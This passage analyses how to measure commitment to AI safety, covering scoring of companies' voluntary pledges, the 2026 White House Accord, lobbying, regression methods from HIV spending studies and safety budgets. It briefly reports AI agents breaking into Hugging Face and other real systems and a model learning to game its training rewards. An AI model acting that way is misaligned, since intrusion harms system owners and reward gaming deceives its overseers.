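| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

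For the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, the researchers decided that a company must name such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of the process for launching a model and authorised their teams to block malicious users. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, but the researchers did not count that as empowering a team and gave it zero. Anthropic also got zero, although it had written that speeding up safety work was a key goal of the whole company.

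The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had had the least time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies.

The researchers put most stress on the result for model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its maker's safeguards, so companies promised to store them securely, limit who can reach them and watch for insiders who might leak them. The paper gives two different averages for how well they did. The abstract says 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed results say 23%, with ten at zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the first and the full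 three points in the second. The average is low either way, but a single company's score can move it by six percentage points.

### What a zero or a one means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief. The indicator for sharing information with governments covers information that is not public, so a company that privately warned officials about a dangerous model would score zero unless it also announced that it had an arrangement for doing so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed this indicator, because they had public agreements with the US AI safety institute.

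Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing proof. They reply that the promises were prominent and public, that the companies claim to support transparency, and that companies control their own scores by choosing what to disclose. They point out that at least one company met each indicator on weights, which suggests that others could disclose more without endangering security. This defends the scores well as a measure of accountability, but less well as a measure of commitment, since a careful company that dislikes publicity would still score badly.

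A score of one is also ambiguous. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but advertising gives them a reason to do that anyway. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got the points for marking such content, and four of Anthropic's 24 points came from this rule. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta scored one on protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

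Companies may have taken even substantial actions for reasons unrelated to their promises. The researchers had their search tool look for company actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed and a year and a half before Apple did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories were already behaving in ways that fitted the commitments. Finding out whether the promises changed anything would require comparing each company's practices before and after it signed, and preferably comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed.

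The scoring was only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers judged all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363 of them (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest by discussion. If both had awarded points at random at the average rate of 53%, they would have agreed about half the time, so their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. That seems fair, since it is hard for two people to agree on whether a company has advanced privacy if nobody has defined what that means.

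The wording of the promises also makes it harder to judge whether companies kept them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time. Wang and colleagues sensibly scored each company's main model at the end of 2024, but a company that had never trained a model above the relevant threshold could argue that several of the promises did not yet apply to it.

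An alternative is to ask the companies, as the journalist Melissa Heikkilä did for *MIT Technology Review* a year after the first signing. Six of the original seven companies answered. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, which broadly matches their own findings. However, companies tend to judge their own conduct generously. Salesforce, for example, counted its programme to reward people who report security flaws as fulfilling one commitment, though it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

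Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that seek such promises:

- Be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Fit each promise to the companies making it. Asking a firm that barely develops models to guard its model weights makes little sense. A 2024 agreement on sexual images made without consent gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.
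- Let the public check, for instance by requiring each company to report what it has done after six months.

They suggest that other companies could copy Anthropic's practice of listing all its voluntary commitments on one web page, with the actions it has taken on each.

### From Seoul to the 2026 Accord

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect. The companies promised to publish a safety framework, so the lack of a published one is enough to show that a company has not kept that promise. The Future of Life Institute found that seven of the nine developers it grades had signed the commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by the middle of 2026. Z.ai and Mistral had not, two years after promising to.

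The check covers fewer than half of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul. It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its published framework. The institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but bases this on Anthropic's own answer to a questionnaire. A company can also keep a promise to publish while weakening what it publishes, which a record of who has published a framework would not show. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

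Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It began as an even looser promise than those of 2023. It is voluntary and fits on one page, and Trump described it as "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, to have internal teams check that the monitoring works, and to work with independent auditors. They had a particular reason to promise that their systems would not hack into others in unintended ways, because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July.

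The Accord has since become more precise. On December 3 officials met the companies and announced a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, each was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and would "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by a given date, but not whether it has kept a promise to advance privacy.

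The Accord still falls short of the standards that Wang and colleagues recommend. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, faces the same milestones as companies that mainly build models. None of the milestones that CNA reports requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and none carries a penalty. Hiring an auditor is also a much smaller step than hiring a good one and acting on unfavorable findings. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) claims that the deal has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is reasonable because the companies choose and pay their auditors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already doubt the independence of outside testers paid by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

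### Public statements and lobbying

Companies also show their preferences when governments propose rules that would bind them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. They concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. The lab's parent company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024. In 2026 a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires independent audits. Four months later both companies signed the Accord and voluntarily promised to work with independent auditors. They may sincerely prefer a flexible promise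 to a badly drafted law, but a promise is also easier to abandon than a law.

The best-documented case is that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who signed the Accord on the company's behalf. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Brockman also co-founded the group, according to the Future of Life Institute. Before the November 2026 elections, Leading the Future was spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 congressional races, while OpenAI's executives were stepping up their calls for federal safety rules. Charlie Blaettler, of a rival group that supports such rules, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion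 is".

OpenAI answered that the Brockmans had given the money personally. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said that the company does not directly fund any such group. Brockman wrote in 2025 that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation, and a spokesman for Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework. Brockman has since told staff that he has no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He called it "so much of a distraction", which sounds more like a concern about publicity than a change of mind.

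The company's answer is partly fair, because a donation by one executive is not a corporate policy. People who accept it should apply the same rule to statements they like, so Musk's personal support for SB 1047 should not count in favour of xAI, which has been silent on most bills. But an executive's authority within the company also matters, and Brockman had enough to commit OpenAI to the Accord. His political spending is therefore at least some evidence of what one of its most powerful people wants.

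Opposing a particular bill does not prove that a company is insincere. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed SB 315, and it has argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation without making anyone safer. One useful way to test this argument is to ask whether the company's preferred outcome would leave any binding rule in place. A federal law with real requirements would do so even if it replaced state laws, whereas blocking state laws while no federal law exists would not. Kraus notes that Congress considered blocking them without a federal law in 2025.

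The institute's reviewers take a side on this question. To earn an A for information sharing and public messaging, a company must publicly advocate stronger safety standards, including in legislation, so it could lose marks for rightly opposing a bad bill. The institute also campaigns for regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and keep lobbying against binding rules. A contradiction between a company's words and conduct is stronger evidence than its position on any one bill, because a company that asks for regulation in public and works against it elsewhere can't blame the gap on disagreement with the graders.

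Anthropic's political spending does match its public positions. It has endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, and in early 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour limits on AI. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, believes that some large companies exaggerate extreme risks to win regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. The donation alone cannot show whether he is right about Anthropic, but it does show that Anthropic was willing to spend $20 million on the policies it says it wants. Brockman's $25 million is evidence of his preferences for the same reason.

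## Spending compared with what would be predicted

The Brockmans' $25 million was more than Anthropic's $20 million, but that doesn't prove they were more committed, because a couple and a company don't have the same amount to give. Comparisons between governments have the same problem. Rich countries spend more than poor ones on almost everything, so a ranking of countries by health budget is largely a ranking by wealth. *Determinants of government HIV/AIDS financing* finds that, across 125 low- and middle-income countries, governments spent more on HIV where incomes were higher and where more people had the virus. A large HIV budget may therefore reflect a strong economy or a bad epidemic rather than a strong commitment.

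In 2006, South Africa's government defended its record on HIV treatment with a raw total. An opinion piece in the *New York Times* had blamed President Thabo Mbeki's denial of AIDS science for the country's reluctance to supply HIV drugs. The South African ambassador called this unfair because the public health service was treating 134,473 people, and Mbeki liked to point out that the programme was the largest in the world. Nattrass, who had co-written the opinion piece, tested its accusation in *Are Country Reputations for Good and Bad Leadership on AIDS Deserved?* (2008) by asking what anyone could reasonably expect of a country in South Africa's position.

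### The residual as a measure of effort

The usual correction is to compare what each actor does with what others in similar circumstances do. A researcher first chooses an outcome, such as spending on HIV, and lists the circumstances that affect it but that the actor cannot control. A regression then finds the formula that best predicts the outcome from those circumstances across all the actors:

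*y* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *e*

- *y* is the outcome for one country, for example the dollars its government spends per person with HIV.
- *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the country's circumstances, such as its income per head and the share of adults with HIV.
- *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the same for every country. Each is the amount by which the outcome typically rises when that circumstance rises by one unit and the others stay the same.
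- *a* is a constant, the starting point to which the formula adds the effects of the circumstances.
- *e* is the residual, the part of the outcome that the formula fails to predict.

The predicted value, *ŷ*, is everything on the right except the residual, *e*, so *e* = *y* − *ŷ*. The most common method, least squares, finds the values of *a* and the *b*s that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. If the residual is positive, the country did more than predicted from its circumstances, and the researcher interprets the difference as effort.

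An example with five invented countries shows how this can change a ranking. Spending is predicted from income per head alone, and the best-fitting formula is *ŷ* = 20 + 0.06 × income, where *ŷ* is predicted spending.

| Country | Income per head | Spending per person with HIV | Predicted spending | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $110 | $80 | +$30 |
| B | $2,000 | $120 | $140 | −$20 |
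| C | $3,000 | $160 | $200 | −$40 |
| D | $4,000 | $280 | $260 | +$20 |
| E | $5,000 | $330 | $320 | +$10 |

Country E spends three times as much as country A, but A is further above its predicted spending than any other country. C spends more than either A or B but ranks last relative to its prediction. Treating these residuals as a measure of effort assumes that only income and effort affect spending, which is never true of real countries.

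### Which countries beat their predictions

Nattrass studied treatment coverage, the share of people needing HIV drugs who were taking them, in 82 developing and transitional countries in December 2006. She chose this outcome because more countries reported it than any other. Her main regression includes ten circumstances. Eight describe income per head, the size and spread of the epidemic, the burden of other diseases, the reach of the health service, political stability and whether the country was an established democracy. The other two are whether it had an early grant from the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and whether it was a focus country for PEPFAR, the US government's HIV aid programme.

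Her second regression adds language diversity, since it costs more to inform and treat people who speak many languages. She kept this out of the main regression because a government may be neglecting some language groups on purpose. The third regression also controls for region, which adjusts each prediction to the usual level of coverage in that part of the world.

Residuals contain the effect of everything the formula leaves out, so Nattrass ignored small ones. She classed a country as doing better than expected only if its coverage was more than 15 percentage points above the prediction in all three regressions, and as doing worse only if its coverage was more than 15 points below in all three.

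| Country | Main regression | With language added | With region added | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | +56.2 | +52.6 | +38.5 | Better than expected |
| Brazil | +43.6 | +31.6 | +16.2 | Better than expected |
| Uganda | +16.7 | +19.9 | +18.2 | Better than expected |
| Malawi | +26.3 | +13.5 | +16.9 | Changes |
| Zambia | −9.0 | −1.2 | +6.8 | As expected |
| Latvia | −55.2 | −35.6 | −6.5 | Changes |
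| South Africa | −36.1 | −24.1 | −42.6 | Worse than expected |

Forty-six countries stayed within 15 points of the prediction in every regression, and 18 changed class between regressions. Only South Africa, Uruguay and Trinidad and Tobago were consistently worse than expected. Eleven were consistently better, counting Mexico, which qualifies easily although Nattrass leaves it out of her written list. The remaining four, including Cuba and Rwanda, lacked language data, so only the main regression covers them.

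South Africa had the largest HIV treatment programme in the world, but it was treating about 32% of the people who needed the drugs, less than half the 68% that the main regression predicted. Nattrass had taken a public position beforehand, but South Africa fell far short of the prediction in all three regressions, so the result probably doesn't depend on her choice of controls.

Brazil's good result is less secure. Brazil was treating 85% of those in need. Its predicted coverage rises from 41% to 53% when language enters the formula, because the formula predicts higher coverage for countries with little language diversity. It rises again to 69% with the regional controls, because coverage is high across Latin America. Nattrass considers it rather arbitrary to hold Brazil to a higher standard merely because of its location. She may be right, but Brazil's final residual is only 1.2 points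 above her cut-off. A cut-off of 17 points would have removed both Brazil and Uganda from the list of consistently good performers.

Desmond, Lieberman and colleagues, in *Relative response* (2008), used the same basic method with fewer controls and more outcomes. Besides treatment coverage, they looked at the share of pregnant women with HIV who received drugs to protect their babies, and at how often orphans attended school compared with other children. They ran a separate regression for each outcome and predicted each country's result from a formula fitted to all the other countries, so that a country's own performance could not affect its prediction.

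The researchers then sorted countries into thirds, which they describe as exceeding, meeting and falling below expectations. They did not publish exact ranks, because these depend on the quality of the data and the choice of variables. They also declined to merge the three outcomes into one score, because they would have had to decide how much weight to give a treated adult relative to an orphan in school. That weighting would have been their own opinion, whereas the outcomes came from a declaration that governments had already accepted at the United Nations. Keeping the outcomes separate also preserves information that an average would conceal. Senegal, for example, was in the top third for treatment but the bottom third for the other two.

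Sorting countries into thirds always puts a third of them above expectations, even if they are all nearly the same, whereas Nattrass's rule can leave most of them in the middle. The two studies also disagree about how well South Africa protected babies from HIV. Desmond and colleagues place it in the top third, while Nattrass finds it 39 points below her prediction. Desmond and colleagues suggest that coverage was so poor elsewhere that any large programme would reach the top group. Twelve of their 55 countries reported covering only 1% of the women who needed the drugs.

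The choice of scale may also matter. Desmond and colleagues score countries on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional differences, so reaching 20% coverage when 10% was predicted counts about five times as much as reaching 80% when 70% was predicted. On Nattrass's scale, the two count equally. Neither scale is wrong, but a reader who sees only the final classes would not know that a choice had been made.

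### What else ends up in the residual

The circumstances in Nattrass's main regression account for about half of the variation in coverage between countries. The other half is the residual, which combines the effects of effort, missing causes and errors in the data. Cambodia's coverage was 59 points above the prediction, one of the largest positive residuals in the study. But according to *Where will the money come from?*, outside agencies have paid for more than 75% of HIV spending in Cambodia. Nattrass controls for whether a country belonged to two particular aid schemes, but not for how much money it received, so part of Cambodia's residual may reflect outside aid rather than its government's effort.

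Errors in the data can also be large. Governments supplied their own figures for the coverage of pregnant women, and nobody independent checked them. Even for treatment, the two studies use different figures for Botswana in the same month, 100% and 95%, a difference equal to a third of Nattrass's cut-off. Two of her regressions predicted that Botswana would treat more than 100% of those in need, so she set its residual to zero, and no additional effort by the government could have raised it.

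The residual doesn't capture all effort. Suppose democratic governments try harder to treat HIV because voters demand it. A regression that controls for democracy will predict higher coverage for every democracy, so the residual will leave out the extra effort. This effect could be large, since established democracies had more than 50% higher coverage in Nattrass's main regression, other things being equal. She included democracy as a sign of good administration, which a government can't create overnight. Desmond and colleagues deliberately left democracy out so that any benefit from it would stay in the score.

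Choosing what to control for therefore means deciding what excuses a government's poor performance. The two studies also disagree about whether to adjust for foreign aid. Nattrass does, because donors often pay organisations that the government doesn't direct, while Desmond and colleagues do not, because a government may have worked hard to attract the donors. They also leave out regional controls, because governments deserve some credit for copying good policies from their neighbours. The choice of controls can greatly change an individual country's result. Latvia has the worst residual of all 82 countries in Nattrass's main regression but an unremarkable one after she adds region, and the few published reports on its treatment programme were broadly positive.

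These disagreements are about responsibility, so statistics cannot settle them. At best, a researcher can publish the results under several defensible sets of controls and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them, as Nattrass did. It would also help to compare each country with its own past, which Desmond and colleagues propose as a next step. A country's geography and languages hardly change in three years, so they cannot explain a rise in its residual over that time, though a new foreign grant or a fall in drug prices could.

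### Predicting spending itself

Both studies aim to judge how hard governments are trying, but they measure services, which Fox and colleagues count as an output of commitment. *Technical efficiency of national HIV/AIDS spending in 78 countries* (Allel, Abou Jaoude and colleagues, 2022) treats spending as the input and services as the output, and estimates how efficiently each country turns one into the other. A government that wastes half of a generous HIV budget may have strong budgetary commitment but poor coverage.

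*Financing HIV Programming* (Galárraga, Wirtz and colleagues, 2013) applies the residual method to domestic HIV funding per person with HIV in 84 low- and middle-income countries, using data mostly from 2009. It predicts funding from income per head, the size of the health sector relative to income, and debt payments per head, which it treats as a sign that the country can borrow. Each additional $100 of income per head raises the expected contribution by $7.80 per person with HIV. Gabon fell furthest short of its expected contribution, by $499 per person with HIV, and Romania exceeded its own by $3,830.

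Some countries' results look very different when the outcome is domestic funding instead of coverage. Malawi's coverage was above the prediction in all three of Nattrass's regressions, and Desmond and colleagues put it in the top third for both treatment and protecting babies. Yet its domestic funding was 88% below the expected level, presumably because donors paid for much of the treatment. Madagascar was in the bottom third for the same two services, but its domestic funding was almost 30 times the expected amount. That figure is probably so high because the expected amount for a country that poor is close to zero, so even a modest sum can be many times larger.

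Spending more than expected isn't always a sign of commitment either. Galárraga and colleagues suggest that Romania's high spending was partly due to inefficient drug purchasing, so some of its score may reflect waste rather than commitment. Mongolia came second, at $2,188 above expectations. Its spending per patient was very high because it had very few people with HIV and spent almost half of its HIV money on prevention, which is meant for people who don't have the virus.

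Low spending can also be a reasonable response to aid. If a finance minister knows that foreign donors will pay for HIV drugs, she may move the government's own money to schools. Galárraga and colleagues identify 17 countries that contributed less than expected and would have had more than enough money for HIV if they had contributed the expected amount. Five of the 17 were among the sample's 11 PEPFAR focus countries. Such a government may care about HIV as much as any other. But a settled intention includes a willingness to bear costs, and a government that stops paying once donors will pay has given little evidence of that willingness.

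The spending figures are also weak, because governments often fail to count HIV care that ordinary clinics provide and don't always know what donors spend in their countries. The formula explains only 35% of the variation, which leaves a larger residual than Nattrass's did. *Financing HIV Programming* reports that changing the type of regression moved between 12 and 19 of the 84 countries into another of its four funding groups, though almost none moved to the opposite group. Spending is closer to commitment than coverage is, but neither is good enough to use alone.

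### When everyone does too little

A regression predicts what countries typically spend, which may be much less than they should. If all five invented governments cut their spending by $50 per person with HIV, the formula would become *ŷ* = −30 + 0.06 × income, but every residual would stay the same, so Country A would still appear to be trying hardest.

Galárraga and colleagues used median regression, which limits the influence of extreme cases by drawing a line with about half the countries on each side. They found 43 countries above the expected contribution and 41 below, and would have found much the same split if every government had halved or doubled its HIV budget. They acknowledge that their approach takes the global status quo as given. Yet if every country below the line had met even this undemanding standard, domestic funding would have grown from $5.1 billion to $7.4 billion,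 turning a $1.5 billion shortage into a $0.8 billion surplus.

A more demanding approach compares each country with the highest spenders. *Future and potential spending on health 2015–40* describes a "frontier", the amount spent by the countries that spend most on health given their level of economic development. In *Potential for additional government spending on HIV/AIDS*, Haakenstad, Moses and colleagues (2019) estimated such a frontier for HIV spending by 137 governments in 2016. Their model gives each government a score between 0 and 1, and dividing its actual spending by the score gives its potential spending. A government that spends $3 per citizen and scores 0.6 could spend $5. They estimated that these governments could raise another $12.1 billion a year (plausible range $8.4 billion to $17.5 billion), which would more than double the roughly $9.7 billion they were spending. Over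 80% of the additional money would come from ten middle-income countries, including China, India, Russia and South Africa.

The frontier has problems too. Haakenstad and colleagues treat a country's existing health budget as one of its circumstances, so a government that neglects health in general gets a low target for HIV. Their formula is also very flexible, with seven circumstances, their squares and the products of each pair, which makes 35 terms before the regional controls. Fitted to only 137 countries, such a formula can put the most a government could spend close to what it chooses to spend. They estimate that Angola could not have spent more in 2016, whereas Galárraga and colleagues found one of the largest shortfalls there seven years earlier. Angola's government may have changed how much it spends, or the two methods may just disagree. The frontier is also based on the countries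 that spend the most for their circumstances, so it is too low if even they spend too little.

Every government can fall short of a fixed norm at the same time. In Abuja in 2001, African leaders pledged to spend at least 15% of their national budgets on improving health. In the same year, a UN declaration repeated the target that rich countries should give 0.7% of their national product in aid. Galárraga and colleagues note that wealthier countries fell short of the aid target. In a median regression on those donors, about half would still have given more than predicted.

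Norms are also easy to check, and when leaders have accepted one themselves, falling short of it breaks a promise. But the Abuja target is the same for every country, regardless of its wealth or the severity of its HIV epidemic, and a government could meet it without spending anything on HIV. A government with only $50 to spend per citizen would have to spend $7.50 of it on health to meet the target, and it might have good reasons to spend some of that on clean water instead.

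Some norms vary with a country's circumstances. Galárraga and colleagues report that from 2012 the Global Fund required governments to contribute a minimum share to the programmes it supported. The minimum was 5% for low-income countries, and 35% and 65% for the lower and upper middle-income groups. A country whose income rises slightly can therefore face a much higher minimum, so they suggest replacing the steps with a formula like theirs, in which the expected contribution rises smoothly with income. This would be fairer, but the expected contribution would again depend on what countries already spend, unless someone decided separately how much is enough. A fixed norm does not require data on dozens of comparable actors, so a researcher could apply one to a single AI developer that disclosed its safety spending.

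## What developers and governments spend on AI safety

AI developers rarely say how much they spend on safety, so outsiders mostly rely on promises, leaks and occasional remarks about staffing. Governments publish budgets for their AI safety institutes. These figures are more reliable, but it is often unclear what to compare them with.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This is the best-known figure for spending on AI safety, but OpenAI apparently broke the promise. Researchers need a lot of computing power to train and test models, so a safety team without it can do little, however many people it has.

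The plan collapsed in less than a year, as Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) recounts. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI then dissolved the team and merged it into its wider research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By late August, at least eight more researchers had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

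Within days of the two resignations, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received what it was promised. According to a summary by Quartz, unnamed people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. People who have just lost an argument with their employer are not neutral, but Leike's public complaint makes their account more believable.

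One source also said that OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% or 5% a year for four years. Under either reading, the promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total could shrink as that total grew. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the second reading would give the team 5 units a year. If the company's total later grew to 1,000 units, OpenAI could keep its promise by giving the team 0.5% of it.

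A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to a second-hand summary on daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is right, OpenAI fell short of even 5% a year, unless its total computing power had grown at least two and a half times since the promise. Because the promise included a number, insiders could at least check it.

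### What developers disclose now

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives one of the few recent figures for staff. It reports that the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

The figure of 150 engineers is a limited measure of Anthropic's spending on AI safety. Fortune (2026) describes the engineers as moving to "security work", but they also worked on reliability and privacy, and people don't usually count keeping a service running as AI safety. The move was also temporary. It followed a security drive that began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did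 about as much work as 38 people would do in a year. Without the total number of engineers at Anthropic, nobody can tell whether 150 is a large share.

Anthropic published the figure a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, when it had a strong reason to want to look responsible. But most of the work came before those incidents, so the work was not just a reaction to bad publicity.

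The same post describes delays that would not appear in any safety budget. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for roughly a month. It flagged over 10% of them for problems and reinstated those only once they were fixed. After the July incidents, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These delays are probably better evidence of commitment than the 150 engineers, because a company competing with rivals loses something each day it holds back. They are hard to add up, though, since only Anthropic knows how much it loses from a day of delay.

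### What counts as safety spending

Before anyone can compare safety budgets, they have to agree on what belongs in them. Anthropic lists four areas in which it thinks it must become better prepared:

- security, which means preventing people from stealing or sabotaging its models
- safeguards against dangerous use
- alignment, which means making sure that models do not cause harm of their own accord
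- policy, which means advocating ways for governments to manage the risks

All four are reasonable, but each includes work that a company indifferent to safety would also pay for. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so it would guard them even if thieves could do no harm with them. Policy work could include lobbying for rules that hurt competitors. Alignment research often also improves the product. For example, stopping a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it more useful to customers, and could also keep it from learning to cheat in more serious ways.

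Spending is evidence of a company's commitment to safety only if the company would not have spent the money anyway. If a developer would spend $80 million on security just to protect its trade secrets and actually spends $100 million, only the extra $20 million is evidence of that commitment. Outsiders can see at most the $100 million. Counting the whole amount overstates the company's commitment, but leaving out everything that also helps the product would exclude some of the most important safety work. It is probably best to report spending that serves both purposes as a separate category.

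Spending required by law raises a similar problem. A developer that tests its models because California or the European Union requires it to has shown that it obeys the law. The spending is better evidence of the government's commitment than of the developer's. A government's own budget can therefore understate its effort, since a law that makes ten companies spend $20 million each on testing costs the treasury very little. Only what a company spends beyond the legal minimum is good evidence of its own commitment, and few companies could easily say how much of their spending the law requires.

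Many employees also divide their time between safety and other work. An engineer who builds a tool to monitor AI agents may be trying to stop them escaping, find out why they crash, or both. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. OpenAI could count the people who built those tools as safety staff, security staff or ordinary engineers. Two companies doing the same work could therefore report very different spending on safety.

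Some researchers count published papers instead, because anybody can read them. But a company chooses what to publish, and it has commercial reasons not to reveal how it makes its models more capable. Suppose a developer writes 50 papers on safety and 400 on capabilities in a year, and publishes 40 of the safety papers and 20 of the capabilities papers. Safety makes up two-thirds of the papers it published but only 11% of the papers it wrote. If it published even fewer of its capabilities papers, it would appear to care more about safety. A publication count can also understate a developer's safety work, since some safety research, such as research on ways around a model's safeguards, is too dangerous to publish in full.

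### Government budgets

Britain's figures are the clearest. Its AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. The science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give it £60 million a year for the following four years "to maintain current operations", a 9% cut even before inflation. The department warned that its actual spending might differ from these figures.

Whether £240 million is a lot depends on the comparison.

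| Compared with | Total | The institute's £240 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The science department's whole research budget, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £58.5 billion | 0.4% |
| The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2 billion | 12% |
| AI funding by UKRI, the main public research funder, 2026 to 2030 | £1.6 billion | Equal to 15% |

The first total covers everything from space to weather forecasting, so it is of little use for judging spending on AI. The second, from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, includes the institute's money. It provides the best of the three comparisons because it sets money for understanding the risks of AI against a plan to use AI more. The third, from the UK government, excludes the institute, and some of the research it funds may itself be about safety. Someone who wanted to praise or criticise the government could choose the total that best supported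 their case.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. If the institute spends this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year. The money was part of an AI package worth more than £700 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, classes at least £415 million of the package as AI security, and the institute's share of that £415 million is 29%. Much of the £415 million is for using AI to provide security, including £60 million for a cyber defence programme that relies on AI agents and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems. These projects would make sense even if AI itself posed no danger.

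The package also includes up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is putting £100 million into the laboratory. The free use doesn't belong in Britain's safety budget, because the government isn't paying for it. The £200 million figure also probably overstates what the companies are giving up, because letting someone use an existing model usually costs its maker less than the list price, and the laboratory's scientists may become paying customers later.

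The US counterpart is much smaller. For 2026, Congress agreed on "up to" $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Federal Budget IQ. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose total budget is $1.85 billion, so it gets at most about 0.5% of that. The same agreement set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's other research on AI and how to measure it.

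*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. That implies about $80 million for Britain, which roughly matches £60 million a year without the new money. The US economy is more than seven times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends over 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy, even though most of the leading developers are American.

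The Trump administration's request for 2027 would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides from NIST. The $11 million figure is slightly higher than other sources give. The request would also cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, so the centre would grow while most of NIST's other programmes shrank. The slides list the aims as speeding up AI innovation, spreading American AI abroad and achieving "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Testing models for dangers could serve those aims, since foreign buyers may prefer a product that a government has checked. But because safety is not the stated goal, the budget increase alone makes the commitment to safety look stronger than the slides support.

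In June 2026 a House committee also advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would have to make a separate decision to provide the money. In November the Associated Press still gave the figure as $10 million a year.

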